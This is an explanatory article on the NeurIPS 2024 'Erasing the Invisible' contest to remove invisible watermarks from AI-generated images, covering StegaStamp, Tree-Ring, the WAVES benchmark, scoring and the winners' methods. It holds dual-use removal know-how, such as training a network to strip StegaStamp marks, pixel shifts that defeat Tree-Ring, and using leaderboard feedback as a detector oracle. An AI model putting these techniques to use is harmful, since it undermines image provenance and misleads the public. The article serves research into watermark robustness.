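# Erasing the Invisible: the NeurIPS 2024 contest to remove watermarks from AI-generated images

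## Invisible watermarks and what was known about removing them by mid-2024

Erasing the Invisible was a competition at NeurIPS 2024, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Entrants received AI-generated images with invisible watermarks and tried to make the watermarks undetectable without visibly damaging the images. The contest drew 2,722 submissions from 298 teams. *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* (2025), by the organisers Ding, An and colleagues, reports that the top five teams in both tracks removed the watermark from at least 89% of the images on average.

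An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in an image that people cannot see but a matching detector can read. Its older use was to protect copyright. For AI-generated images, the aim is to show provenance, meaning where an image came from and how someone made or changed it. A company marks every picture its generator produces, then runs its detector on suspicious pictures found later. The detector may report only whether the mark is present, or it may identify the user who made the image. The mark has to survive ordinary changes to pictures online, such as compression and cropping, as well as deliberate attempts to remove it.

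### How a detector decides

A watermarking scheme performs three operations, which *WAVES* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024) calls embed, decode and verify. Embedding puts a message into an image. Decoding takes an image and returns a message, usually with some errors. Verifying compares the decoded message with the owner's message and declares a watermark if the two are close enough.

How close is enough? Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, a NeurIPS 2024 paper, work with messages of 32 bits. A decoder pointed at an unmarked image still returns 32 bits, and each has an even chance of agreeing with the owner's string, so about 16 match by luck. For a message of *k* bits and a threshold of *τ* matches, the chance of a false alarm is

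$$\frac{1}{2^k}\sum_{i=\tau}^{k}\binom{k}{i}$$

Zhao and colleagues count a watermark as detected when at least 23 of the 32 bits match, which gives a false alarm rate of about 1%. Limiting false alarms to one in a thousand would require 26 matches.

So the owner first picks a tolerable false positive rate, the share of unwatermarked images that the detector wrongly flags, and this determines the threshold. Out of a million ordinary photographs, a 1% rate means 10,000 are wrongly flagged, and a 0.1% rate means 1,000. An and colleagues chose 0.1% because labelling a real image as AI-made does so much harm, and the contest used the same figure. They also objected to AUROC, a popular summary of performance over all possible thresholds on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, because a scheme can have a high AUROC and still catch few watermarks when the false positive limit is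 strict.

The formula above only works for bit strings, which makes different kinds of schemes hard to compare. The contest instead set its threshold from data. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) describes a calibration on 10,000 unwatermarked images, where a 0.1% limit on false alarms allows about ten.

### StegaStamp and Tree-Ring

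Entrants in the contest's beige-box track knew the watermarking method but not its settings or keys. The winners identify the track's two schemes as a modified StegaStamp and a variant of Tree-Ring.

*StegaStamp* (Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng, 2019) was designed to hide web links in printed photographs so that a phone could read them like QR codes, not to mark AI-generated images. It uses two neural networks. The encoder takes an image and a 100-bit string and produces a faint pattern, which the system adds to the image. The decoder takes an image and returns 100 bits. The two networks train together, with a stage between them that deliberately damages the image through a random tilt in perspective, blur, shifts in colour and brightness, noise and JPEG compression. This roughly imitates printing a picture and photographing the print. The decoder is trained to recover the string despite the damage,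 and its errors feed back through this stage to the encoder, which gradually learns to write the bits in a form that survives.

Training minimises a weighted sum of four penalties. One is for incorrectly decoded bits. The other three are for changes in appearance, and they grow with the size of the added pattern, the perceptual difference from the original and the success of a critic network trained to detect encoded images. Tancik and colleagues had to start the three appearance weights at zero and raise them only after the decoder had become accurate.

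StegaStamp's decoder recovered an average of 98.7% of the bits from 1,890 photographs of prints and screens, but the watermark reduces image quality. Zhao and colleagues later noticed blurring in StegaStamp images and measured a PSNR, a pixel-level score of closeness to the original, of 28.5 decibels, compared with 39 to 42 for three other schemes.

Tree-Ring leaves the finished image alone. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from an array of random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. With a common sampling method called DDIM, those steps add no further randomness, so the same prompt and starting noise always give the same picture. Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, hide the watermark in that starting noise:

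1. Draw the noise and take its Fourier transform, which rewrites the array as a sum of waves of different frequencies.
2. Overwrite a disc of values around the centre, where the low frequencies sit, with a secret key. The key in the best version is a set of concentric rings, each with one constant value.
3. Transform back and let the model generate an image from the altered noise as usual.
4. To test an image later, run the diffusion process backwards and estimate the noise it came from. This takes the model itself but not the prompt.
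5. Take the Fourier transform of the estimate and measure its average distance from the key.

If *M* is the disc, *k*\* the key and *x*′ the estimated noise, the distance is

$$d = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}\left|k_i^{*} - \mathcal{F}(x')_i\right|$$

and the detector reports a watermark when *d* falls below the threshold. The rings have a purpose. Rotating a picture rotates its Fourier transform, and a ring looks the same after a rotation. The ring values come from the same bell curve as the noise, so the model receives something close to its usual input.

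*Hidden in the Noise* (2024) notes that a detector can tell only a small number of Tree-Ring keys apart. The scheme is therefore better at showing that an image came from a model than at identifying which user made it, a weakness that was apparent early.

Wen and colleagues called their watermark, Tree-Ring, "far more robust" than the alternatives then in use. They tested it against six ordinary manipulations: rotation, JPEG compression, cropping with rescaling, blur, noise and changes in brightness. On images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, the ring version averaged an AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.854 for the best rival, RivaGAN. At a 1% false positive rate, Tree-Ring detected only 69% of the watermarked images on average, and RivaGAN detected 45%. These results support the claim, but the tests did not include attacks that used a generative model.

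### Turning image generators on watermarks

In 2023 two groups did that at about the same time. Both used what is now called a regeneration attack, which adds enough random noise to a watermarked image to mask the faint signal, then cleans up the result with a generative model that has learned what images look like but has no information about the watermark.

Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, a University of Maryland group that included Soheil Feizi, proved a limit on what any detector can do afterwards. Call the share of watermarked images it misses *e*₀ and the share of clean images it wrongly flags *e*₁. Then

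$$e_0 + e_1 \;\geq\; 1 - \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;W}{2\sqrt{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}}\right)$$

Here *W* is the distance between the distributions of watermarked and clean images, and *ᾱ* falls from 1 towards 0 as the attacker adds more noise. The function erf is zero at zero and rises towards 1. If the watermark changes images only slightly, or the noise is heavy, the right-hand side approaches 1, which is the sum of the two error rates for a detector that guesses at random. The owner of such a low-perturbation watermark can reduce either misses or false alarms but cannot keep both low. In the paper's experiments, the attack reduced the AUROC of several such schemes to below 0.65 with small changes to the images.

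For a watermark that changes images a lot, the bound is not useful, and Tree-Ring resisted this attack. Saberi and colleagues therefore trained their own classifier to separate watermarked from unwatermarked images, then computed tiny pixel changes that made it misclassify them. These also worked against the real detector, and changes of at most 2 parts in 255 per pixel cut Tree-Ring's AUROC to 0.14, which is worse than guessing. StegaStamp needed changes of about 12 parts in 255, which might be visible. The researchers also forged watermarks by blending a watermarked image of pure noise into clean photographs, which detectors then flagged as watermarked.

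The paper concludes that robust watermarking is "challenging, but not necessarily impossible". Feizi was more pessimistic about low-perturbation methods in an interview for Tech Brew's *Is trying to watermark AI images a losing battle?*, saying that "reliable methods won't be possible even in the future". The theorem is good grounds for his view as long as *W* stays small, but it does not cover a scheme like Tree-Ring.

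Zhao and colleagues reached a similar limit by a different route. Their attack converts the image into another representation, adds noise of strength *σ*, and reconstructs. Let Δ be the largest change the watermark makes to an image and *L* the factor by which the conversion shrinks or stretches that change. For a false positive rate *ε*₁, every possible detector then misses at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon_1) - \frac{L\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

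of the watermarked images, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose *σ* equals *L*Δ. At a 1% false positive rate the detector misses at least 91% of watermarks, and at the contest's 0.1% at least 98%. A second theorem covers quality: if the generative model can restore a noisy clean image, it can restore the watermarked version nearly as well.

The experiments agreed with the theory. The attack removed 98% of RivaGAN watermarks while keeping the PSNR above 30 decibels. StegaStamp was the most resistant of the four schemes that alter finished images, and only a diffusion model with a lot of noise could remove it. Tree-Ring detection stayed at 99.8% or better after a diffusion attack. Zhao and colleagues therefore advised the field to move from pixel-level marks to "semantic" ones, which change the picture but keep its content.

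Zhao and colleagues class Tree-Ring as a somewhat visible watermark, because the marked picture differs from the one the same prompt would otherwise have produced. Wen and colleagues call it truly invisible, because nobody looking at the picture can tell it is marked. Both are right, because they use "visible" in different senses. The second sense is surely the one that matters to a viewer, but the theorem depends only on the first, which is why it does not cover Tree-Ring.

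### WAVES

By the start of 2024, results were hard to compare because each group had used its own attacks, quality measures and false positive rates. An and colleagues built the WAVES benchmark to make them comparable. It ran 26 attacks at a range of strengths on three watermarks, and measured detection at a 0.1% false positive rate and image quality on eight metrics. A 2025 survey, *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, describes WAVES as the first comprehensive benchmark of its kind. *WARP* (2026) is a more recent one.

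The attacks fall into three classes. Distortions are ordinary edits such as rotation and blur. Regeneration includes the attack above and a repeated version called "rinsing", which passes the image through a diffusion model several times. Adversarial attacks make small calculated pixel changes. Some are designed to scramble the image's representation inside a neural network, and others to fool a stand-in detector of the kind Saberi and colleagues trained. The third watermark in the test, Stable Signature, is built into the decoder, the part of an image generator that turns its internal representation into pixels.

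| Attack | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 38% | 59% | 36% |
| Blur | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| JPEG compression | 93% | 79% | 100% |
| One diffusion regeneration | 61% | 0% | 94% |
| Four regenerations in a row | 44% | 0% | 91% |
| Scrambling the representation, using the generator's own encoder | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| Stand-in detector trained on two users' images | 49% | 100% | 100% |

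*Share of watermarked images still detected, averaged over attack strengths and rounded, from An and colleagues.*

StegaStamp was the most robust of the three overall. Rotation and blur weakened it most, but they clearly reduced image quality. Stable Signature failed under regeneration because the attacker's model rebuilds the image with a different decoder that adds no watermark. Tree-Ring's detector converts the image into the generator's internal representation before running diffusion backwards, so an attacker who disturbs that representation can prevent detection with almost no visible change to the image. This attack is much easier when the encoder is public, as it was for OpenAI's DALL·E 3, and An and colleagues warned developers against making encoders public.

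WAVES contradicts Zhao and colleagues, who had found that regeneration barely affected Tree-Ring. The gap is probably partly due to differences in measurement. Zhao and colleagues reported one strength of the diffusion attack at a 1% false positive rate, while WAVES averaged over several strengths at 0.1%. Still, Tree-Ring lost more than a third of its detections to a single off-the-shelf regeneration in WAVES, which makes it a poor candidate for the safe alternative.

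WAVES also showed that the stand-in detector attack depends on its training images. Saberi and colleagues had trained their detector on marked and unmarked images from the same generator, but An and colleagues pointed out that a company that marks all its output never releases unmarked images. When they substituted real photographs, the attack failed completely, apparently because the detector learned to tell photographs from AI images instead of detecting the watermark. Training on the marked images of two different users worked, however, and any customer with two accounts could collect those. An and colleagues' proposed remedies included combining different watermarks in the hope that each would resist attacks that defeat the other.

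In June 2024, *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* described another problem with Tree-Ring. Averaging many images watermarked with it reveals a faint ripple that is the same whatever the images show, and an attacker can use this pattern to remove or forge the watermark.

The contest's organisers had done much of this research themselves. *Erasing the Invisible*, by Ding, Rabbani and colleagues, lists among them Yuxin Wen and Tom Goldstein, who helped create Tree-Ring, and Saberi and Feizi, who helped break it. Xuandong Zhao, Lei Li and Yu-Xiang Wang had co-written the regeneration paper, and Bang An, Mucong Ding, Tahseen Rabbani and Furong Huang had worked on WAVES. The organisers name WAVES as their inspiration on the contest's site, NeurIPS's *Erasing the Invisible* (2024).

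The researchers had chosen all the attacks in their earlier tests themselves, and in WAVES the attackers mostly knew nothing about the watermarking scheme. An and colleagues expected someone who knew the algorithm to do better. In mid-2024 it was still unclear how well a watermark would survive many motivated attackers who could adapt to whatever they found in the images.

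## How the contest was run and scored, and who won

Most of the contest's organisers worked at the University of Maryland. Others came from Yale, Johns Hopkins, Carnegie Mellon, UC Berkeley and UC San Diego. Furong Huang said the idea came from a casual chat between academics, according to *UMD Researchers Organize NeurIPS Competition to Improve AI Watermarks*, a news story from TRAILS, a Maryland institute for trustworthy AI. Trufo, a watermarking start-up, partnered with another Maryland institute to offer $7,000 in prizes.

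### Timetable, tracks and prizes

Ding and colleagues announced in the NeurIPS listing that the contest would run from 18 July to 31 October 2024, but it started and finished later. Registration and a warm-up phase opened on 31 July, according to the contest's site, *Erasing the Invisible* (2024). The organisers twice postponed the start of submissions, which opened on 16 September. They moved the deadline from 5 to 7 November because of a problem with Codabench, the platform that hosted the contest. They announced the winners at a NeurIPS workshop on 15 December.

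During the warm-up, entrants could practise with a kit of sample models, watermarks and images. The real contest used different ones, but the *Erasing the Invisible* site told entrants in advance that the final scoring would be based on the measures in the kit.

The contest had two tracks, and teams could enter both. In the black-box track, entrants received watermarked images but no information about the watermarking method, because companies often keep their methods confidential. In the beige-box track, each image came with a label naming its method. The *Erasing the Invisible* site lists prizes of $3,200, $1,200 and $700 for the top three black-box teams, and $1,200 and $700 for the top two beige-box teams. Each person could have only one account and join only one team, and teams could not share code with each other.

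The 298 teams made about nine submissions each on average.

### How many images the contest used

According to the NeurIPS listing, entrants would develop their attacks on 10,000 images, and the final evaluation would use 50,000. But the winners, Shamshad and colleagues, report that each track had 300 images. In the beige-box track, half had StegaStamp watermarks and half had Tree-Ring watermarks.

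The published scores support the smaller number, 300 images. With 300 images, the share still detected must be a whole number divided by 300, so its third decimal, after rounding, can only be 0, 3 or 7. Shamshad and colleagues publish eight different detection scores, and all eight fit this pattern, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The 10,000 images mentioned in their paper are the unwatermarked ones used to set the detector's threshold.

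The change also removed a safeguard. Entrants uploaded finished images instead of programs, so the scores could not measure how well an attack would work on images its makers had never seen.

### The detection score

Each entry received a detection score, *A*, and a quality score, *Q*. Lower was better for both. The first is

$$A = \frac{\text{attacked images still flagged as watermarked}}{\text{all watermarked images}}$$

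at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The organisers set each method's threshold from the distances between the owner's message and what the decoder returned for the 10,000 unwatermarked images.

Shamshad and colleagues put the threshold at the "0.001st percentile" of those distances, but they give the false positive rate as 0.1%, which corresponds to the 0.1st percentile. In a sample of 10,000 images, the 0.1st percentile cuts off ten images, while the 0.001st cuts off a tenth of one image. They probably meant the fraction 0.001. A detector that actually used the 0.001st percentile would miss more watermarks and make the attacks look better.

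Ten images are also too few to set a threshold precisely, so by chance alone the detector's true false positive rate could be anywhere between about 0.05% and 0.17%.

### The quality score

The second score combines eight measures of how far an attack changed or degraded the images. Serzhenko, Khaertdinova and colleagues (2025), in *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm*, give the formula:

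$$\begin{aligned}
Q ={}& 0.00153\,\text{FID} + 0.00507\,\text{CLIP-FID} - 0.00222\,\text{PSNR} - 0.113\,\text{SSIM} \\
&- 0.0988\,\text{NMI} + 0.341\,\text{LPIPS} + 0.045\,\Delta\text{Aesthetics} - 0.144\,\Delta\text{Artifacts}
\end{aligned}$$

| Measure | What it captures | Better for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | How close the pixels are to the original's | Higher |
| SSIM (structural similarity) | How well local patterns of brightness and contrast match | Higher |
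| NMI (normalised mutual information) | How well the pixel values of one image predict those of the other | Higher |
| LPIPS | How different the two images look, as estimated by a neural network | Lower |
| FID (Fréchet inception distance) | How much the attacked images as a group differ from the originals in features that an image-recognition network extracts | Lower |
| CLIP-FID | The same comparison, using a network trained to match pictures with captions | Lower |
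| ΔAesthetics | Change in a predicted rating of how attractive the image is | No loss of appeal |
| ΔArtifacts | Change in a predicted rating of visible flaws | No added flaws |

The weights are hard to compare directly because the measures have different scales. A rise of 0.1 in LPIPS raises *Q* by 0.034, about as much as a rise of 22 in FID or a fall of 15 decibels in PSNR. The signs on the last two terms make sense if the organisers subtracted the attacked image's rating from the original's, because lost appeal and added flaws would then both increase *Q*.

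The printed formula shows which measures counted, but it does not reproduce the leaderboard and is probably missing a constant. As printed, it would give a negative *Q* to an attack that barely changed the images, and because the total score squares *Q*, preserving the images so well would worsen the attacker's score. Shamshad and colleagues say that the organisers normalised each measure, and this step may have added the constant. Their results also suggest that the printed formula lacks one. The six of eight measures they report for their StegaStamp images together contribute about −0.10, yet their *Q* for the whole track was 0.153.

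*Q* can also overstate visible damage. PSNR and SSIM compare images point by point, so they fall sharply if the whole picture shifts slightly to one side. The winners shifted the Tree-Ring images by seven pixels, which a viewer would hardly notice.

### The total

The total is the distance from a perfect score of zero on both counts:

$$\text{Total} = \sqrt{A^2 + Q^2}$$

For the winning beige-box entry, *A* was 0.037 and *Q* was 0.153:

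$$\sqrt{0.037^2 + 0.153^2} = \sqrt{0.00137 + 0.02341} = 0.157$$

Quality accounts for about 94% of the sum under the square root. If the team had erased every remaining watermark without changing *Q*, its total would have improved only from 0.157 to 0.153.

This affected how the winners designed their attack. An early version left 7 of the 300 images detectable, with a *Q* of 0.192 and a total of 0.193. Two further steps restored some of the lost image quality but raised the number of detectable images to 11. The team accepted the weaker removal because the total fell to 0.157.

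Anshuman Suri, an entrant who did not place, argued in *My submission to the ETI Challenge* that a practical attacker would care much more about image quality than about detection, because someone uploading pictures to a platform can try again if a filter catches one. That is reasonable where failed attempts have no consequences, but less so where one detection could expose the account.

### Who won

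A team from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), in the United Arab Emirates, won both tracks.

| Track and place | Team | *A* | *Q* | Total | Images still detected | 95% range for *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, 1st | MBZUAI | 0.043 | 0.136 | 0.143 | 13 of 300 | 2.5–7.3% |
| Black-box, 2nd | Sharif | 0.063 | 0.158 | 0.170 | 19 of 300 | 4.1–9.7% |
| Black-box, 3rd | UFL (disputed) | 0.087 | 0.177 | 0.197 | 26 of 300 | 6.0–12.4% |
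| Beige-box, 1st | MBZUAI | 0.037 | 0.153 | 0.157 | 11 of 300 | 2.1–6.4% |
| Beige-box, 2nd | Sony | 0.050 | 0.176 | 0.183 | 15 of 300 | 3.1–8.1% |
| Beige-box, 3rd | Sharif | 0.127 | 0.222 | 0.256 | 38 of 300 | 9.4–16.9% |

*Teams and scores from Shamshad and colleagues. The last two columns follow from A and the 300 images in each track, using the Wilson method for the ranges.*

The winners' headline figure of 95.7% removal is their black-box result. In the beige-box track they removed 96.3%.

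Shamshad and colleagues and TRAILS agree on the top three in the beige-box track but disagree about third place in the black-box track. Shamshad and colleagues give it to "Team-UFL", presumably from the University of Florida, while TRAILS gives it to researchers from Sony. *Winning Solution to the NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*, a poster by Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, has the same scores under different team names. It lists Sony's beige-box team as "Asky" and the third black-box team as "Yepenh", so these were at least separate entries. TRAILS describes the Sharif entrant in the beige-box track as a student working alone.

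Ding and colleagues report that the top five teams removed the watermark from at least 89% of images on average, which leaves an average of no more than 33 of a track's 300 images detectable per team. Individual teams may have removed fewer than 89%. The top three beige-box teams left about 7% detectable on average, so if the average for all five was close to 11%, the fourth and fifth must have averaged about 17%, or roughly 50 images each.

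### How precise the scores are

With 300 images, a few can separate one team from another. Shamshad and colleagues say they beat the runners-up on detection by 26% in the beige-box track and 31.7% in the black-box track, which amounts to leads of four and six images.

The ranges in the table overlap heavily for first and second place in both tracks. An image-by-image comparison would be a more sensitive test, because the teams attacked the same pictures. But even if MBZUAI's 11 surviving beige-box watermarks were all among Sony's 15, the teams would differ on only four images, all in MBZUAI's favour, and chance would produce a split that one-sided one time in eight. The gap of 27 images between first and third place is too large to attribute to chance.

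MBZUAI had the lowest *A* and the lowest *Q* in both tracks, so it would have won overall under any sensible way of combining removal and quality.

A low average can also hide a watermark that survived fairly well. TRAILS counts eight watermarking pipelines in the contest. Two were in the beige-box track, so the black-box track would have had the other six if the tracks shared none. Shamshad and colleagues sorted the black-box images by visible traces into groups of 102, 49, 49 and 100, which would fit six methods with about 50 images each. In the extreme case, which the published total doesn't rule out, all 13 of MBZUAI's surviving watermarks came from one such method, which would have kept 26% of its marks, compared with an average of 4.3%.

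### A perfect score on half the images

Serzhenko and colleagues finished fifth and report removing the watermark from all 150 of their test images, with *A* at zero and *Q* at 0.130. Those images carried StegaStamp watermarks and made up half of the beige-box track. The same scores over the whole track would have given a total of 0.130 and first place, so the team must have done much worse on the Tree-Ring half. Even for StegaStamp, the result is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 2%. They count 65 participants, far fewer than the contest's 298 teams, presumably because they mean only those ranked in one track.

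Their result also shows a limit of *A* as a measure of removal. The attack read the hidden message, swapped every 0 and 1, and wrote the result over the original. The detector flagged only messages close to the owner's, so it missed these images, although each still carried a StegaStamp watermark. An owner who also looked for unusually poor matches could have caught this, because an unmarked image matches about 50 of StegaStamp's 100 bits by chance, while an image with the opposite message matches almost none.

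### What the leaderboard gave away

Shamshad and colleagues could query the leaderboard up to five times a day, which allows 265 attempts over the 53-day submission phase, or 265 per track if each track had its own limit. Each attempt ran the organisers' secret detector on the team's images.

This feedback is a lot of help to an attacker who is supposed to know nothing about the watermark. An entrant could change one group of images, leave the rest alone and see how far *A* fell. In principle this would work even for a single image, since removing one watermark lowers *A* by 0.003. The winners learned from their leaderboard results that one diffusion model removed watermarks better than the others they had tried.

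The black-box track therefore tested attackers who did not know the watermarking method but could check their results. Some real attackers are in that position, for example when a company offers a public detector or a platform labels the watermarked images it finds. Without such feedback, an attacker would have to guess when to stop and would probably leave more watermarks or damage the images more.

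Repeated scoring on the same 300 images also lets a team tune its attack to those images. Sawant, Bartakke and colleagues, students at the University of California, San Diego, later rebuilt the winning entry and tested it on pictures they had made themselves. *Adaptive VAE and Clustered Diffusion for Near-Perfect Watermark Removal* reports that their best sideways shift for Tree-Ring was 14 pixels, and that the detector still caught about 16% of the images at a 0.1% false positive rate. In the contest, the winners had used a shift of seven pixels and left at most 11 of the 150 Tree-Ring images detectable, or 7%. The students had no access to the official scoring server, and their Tree-Ring was not necessarily the contest's variant, so the gap could come from tuning, different watermarks or both. Still, the result suggests that the contest's removal rates may differ on other images.

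### Why the tracks cannot be compared

MBZUAI's total was better in the black-box track (0.143) than in the beige-box track (0.157). The tracks used different images and a different mix of watermarks, so this gap doesn't show that knowing the watermarking method makes an attack harder. A watermark that needs heavier editing raises *Q* however much the attacker knows. The first prize was also more than twice as large in the black-box track, which may have drawn more effort.

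The tracks were not fully separate. Teams could enter both, and the beige-box labels named two watermarking methods they could also consider when attacking the unlabelled black-box images. MBZUAI reused its beige-box attacks on three of its four black-box groups. To measure how much knowing the method helped, the organisers would have had to give two sets of teams the same images but only one set the labels.

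### What human judges added

An entrant who knows the quality formula can optimise for it directly. Suri did this, adjusting images to improve five of the eight measures while disrupting the watermark. An attack could in theory get a good *Q* even if its images looked damaged to people. The organisers therefore said that human judges would select the winners, "to avoid any hacks on quality metrics", and required leading teams to submit their methods and code to win a prize.

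The winners' tables list the top three in each track by total score, so there is no sign that the judges changed those places. If they did change something, that could explain the disagreement over third place in the black-box track. Their inspection makes it more credible that the winning images looked good. But people cannot see the watermarks, so the contest relied entirely on its detectors to confirm that they were gone.

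## Why the watermarks failed, and what the organisers and later studies concluded

TRAILS describes the contest's eight watermarking pipelines as ranging from older, basic models to state-of-the-art methods. Two were the beige-box track's StegaStamp and Tree-Ring variants, but neither TRAILS nor the winners, Shamshad and colleagues, name the other six or give a removal rate for each scheme. Serzhenko and colleagues report a perfect score for removing StegaStamp. The warm-up kit included Stable Signature images, which Hwang, Woo and colleagues (2024) used in *Invisible Watermarks*, but the contest itself used different watermarks.

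### StegaStamp's regular trace

StegaStamp's encoder is a fixed neural network, so it leaves a similar pattern in every picture it marks. Anyone who has an encoder can make unlimited examples of that pattern and train a second network to remove it. The MBZUAI team did this with a public copy of StegaStamp in less than two hours of training on one graphics processor. The attack worked even though the contest used a modified StegaStamp whose settings the team did not know. Keeping the settings secret therefore gives little protection if different versions of a scheme leave similar patterns.

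The winning team trained its network to turn each marked picture into the same picture with the opposite message. Serzhenko and colleagues' entry had the same aim. Where the network succeeded, an owner who checked for unusually poor matches might have caught the winners' images too.

The network also degraded colour and contrast, which the team repaired in two stages. *A* rose from 0.023 to 0.033 and then 0.037, while *Q* fell from 0.192 to 0.161 and then 0.153. Both repairs make the cleaned picture more like the watermarked one, so some of the watermark may return along with the colour and detail. Shamshad and colleagues write that the repairs do not reintroduce it. The rise in *A* suggests that they do, but the difference is only four images, too few to show what would happen on other pictures.

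The gain in quality was much larger. On the StegaStamp images, the repairs raised PSNR from 21.9 to 28.1 decibels and cut LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look, from 0.264 to 0.078. Zhao and colleagues had earlier measured a PSNR of 28.5 decibels between StegaStamp images and their unmarked originals, so by this rough comparison, removing the watermark changed an image about as much as adding it had.

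### Tree-Ring's need for alignment

Tree-Ring's detector estimates the noise an image came from and compares its Fourier values with a secret set of rings. Each Fourier value has a size and a phase, which records where the crests of that wave fall. Moving a picture sideways leaves the sizes alone but changes the phases. If *θ* is the change in phase at one frequency, a key value *k*\* that matched perfectly before the move now adds

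$$\left|k^{*} - e^{-i\theta}k^{*}\right| = 2\,|k^{*}|\,\left|\sin(\theta/2)\right|$$

to the total from which the detector computes its average distance. For small moves, *θ* grows with the frequency and the size of the move, so a shift that a viewer would hardly notice can put the distance above the detection threshold. The formula is exact only for the noise array. A shift of the finished picture affects the noise estimate less predictably, because the detector has to run the picture through an encoder and the reversed diffusion process first.

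The rings in Tree-Ring's watermark were meant to survive rotation, though it is doubtful that they do. When Hwang and colleagues rebuilt Tree-Ring, their version matched the original on unattacked images, but under rotation its AUROC was 0.463, no better than guessing, compared with 0.935 in the original paper. They suggest that rotating the pixels does not rotate the generator's internal representation in the same way, so the rings no longer line up with the key.

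A detector could try several alignments and keep the best match. Each extra try would add a chance of a false alarm, so the owner would need a stricter threshold and would miss some watermarked images.

### Sorting the unlabelled images

Black-box entrants had no labels, but many of the images showed recognisable traces of their watermarks. The MBZUAI team inspected all 300 images and their Fourier spectra by eye, then sorted the images into four groups.

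| Sign of a watermark | Images | Winners' general approach |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern along the border | 49 | Attack built for StegaStamp |
| Circular pattern in the spectrum | 49 | Attack built for StegaStamp |
| Square pattern in the spectrum | 100 | Light regeneration and the attack built for Tree-Ring |
| None | 102 | Heavier regeneration |

*Groups and approaches from Shamshad and colleagues.*

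The team used its StegaStamp attack on images with circular patterns, even though these patterns look like an obvious sign of Tree-Ring. A sign was useful if it separated one group of images from another, even if it didn't reveal the watermarking method, because the team could then use the leaderboard to find out which attack worked on each group.

The images with no visible sign of a watermark lost the most quality. With no clue to the watermark, the team chose a stronger regeneration attack, which removed some fine detail. In a separate test, PSNR fell abruptly from 26 to 22 decibels once the regeneration attack passed a certain strength.

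This is evidence that some watermarks make removal more difficult. The marks themselves may have been more resistant, or the team may have used a stronger attack than necessary because it did not know what it was attacking. Either way, a watermark that leaves no recognisable sign makes it harder for an attacker to choose an efficient, specific attack.

### Attacks that did not work

Many plausible attacks failed, which the headline removal rates can obscure. Shamshad and colleagues tried redrawing pictures from their outlines and captions. The results looked coherent, but most of the watermarks survived, probably because the new pictures followed the originals so closely. Repeated regeneration removed most watermarks but washed out textures. Reconstructing pictures with an untrained neural network also weakened most watermarks, but it smoothed detail and shifted colours. Sharpening, colour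 changes and edits to the frequency spectrum damaged the pictures and left watermarks partly intact.

The team also tried to scramble the images' representations inside several encoders, but this had no meaningful effect. A similar attack in WAVES had cut Tree-Ring's detection rate to 45%, but that attack used the generator's own encoder. The organisers did not tell entrants which generator had made the images, which may explain the difference.

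Suri, too, found that compression, added noise and combinations of the two left most watermarks in place, and was surprised that they were so robust. Repeated regeneration was the most useful part of Suri's entry, and it worked better when combined with small adversarial changes. So the watermarks held up quite well against ordinary edits and failed mainly against attackers who studied them.

### The organisers' lessons and double watermarking

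According to TRAILS, the organisers concluded that the winners all tailored their attacks to the watermarks. Beige-box teams matched an attack to each labelled method, and black-box teams sorted the images first. The organisers also concluded that most of the eight pipelines "weren't robust enough" against the top teams.

Furong Huang also found that double watermarking, or putting two different watermarks in one image, was a "strong mitigation", according to *Highlights from the First ICLR 2025 Watermarking Workshop* (2025), the organisers' summary of the workshop where Huang gave a talk. The summary gives no figures for the claim.

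How much could a second watermark help? Suppose an attacker removes the first with probability *p*₁ and the second with probability *p*₂, and the two outcomes are independent. The chance that at least one survives is

$$1 - p_1 p_2$$

If an attacker removes each of an image's two watermarks 89% of the time, the contest's headline figure for the top five teams, 21% of images stay detectable, compared with 11% for a single watermark. At the winners' beige-box rate of 96.3%, the share rises from 3.7% to 7.3%. Detection roughly doubles, but most images still lose both marks. Using two detectors also raises the chance of a false alarm, so each would need a false-alarm limit of about 0.05% to keep the total at the contest's 0.1%.

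Double watermarking would work much better against an attacker who did not know about the second mark and used an attack that affected only the first. If the attacker knew about both, the main benefit would probably be that two attacks damage the image more than one, which would affect *Q* more than *A*.

The contest may have tested this idea, since TRAILS mentions "complex compositions" among the black-box watermarks, which could mean images with more than one watermark. Even if all the black-box watermarks that the winners failed to remove were in one group of about 50 images with two watermarks each, about three-quarters of that group would have passed as unmarked.

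Later studies have mostly tested whether two watermarks can share an image without damaging each other. When Hwang and colleagues added a StegaStamp watermark over a Tree-Ring watermark, StegaStamp's decoder still recovered 99.8% of the bits. Tree-Ring detection at a 1% false positive rate fell only from 96% to 95%, though they had expected the Tree-Ring watermark to become undetectable. *Made to Measure* (2026) combined three newer schemes, VINE, TrustMark and VideoSeal, on 100 images, and every decoder could still recover its own watermark whatever the order of embedding. These figures are for unattacked images.

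Some watermarks interfere with each other. *Signpost Watermarking* (2026) measured how well a first watermark survives when someone adds a second and the image is then distorted. One version of TrustMark kept only 68.7% of its bits correct when the second mark was Zoetrope, where guessing would give 50%. It kept 92.9% correct when the second was a mark that the researchers had trained to avoid interfering with other decoders. Two other schemes, PixelSeal and MaskWM, stayed at 97% or higher with all the second marks tested.

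*WARP* found that stronger watermarks often erase weaker ones, even when the two affect image quality about equally. Watermarking an image again with the same method usually removes the first mark. Marks added after generation had almost no effect on watermarks built in during generation. The safest pair therefore seems to be one built in and one added afterwards, such as Tree-Ring and StegaStamp.

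The evidence supports double watermarking as a practical option, but no public numbers yet support Huang's stronger claim about attackers. That claim also depends on the two watermarks having different weaknesses, and a newer attack exploits a weakness that many schemes share.
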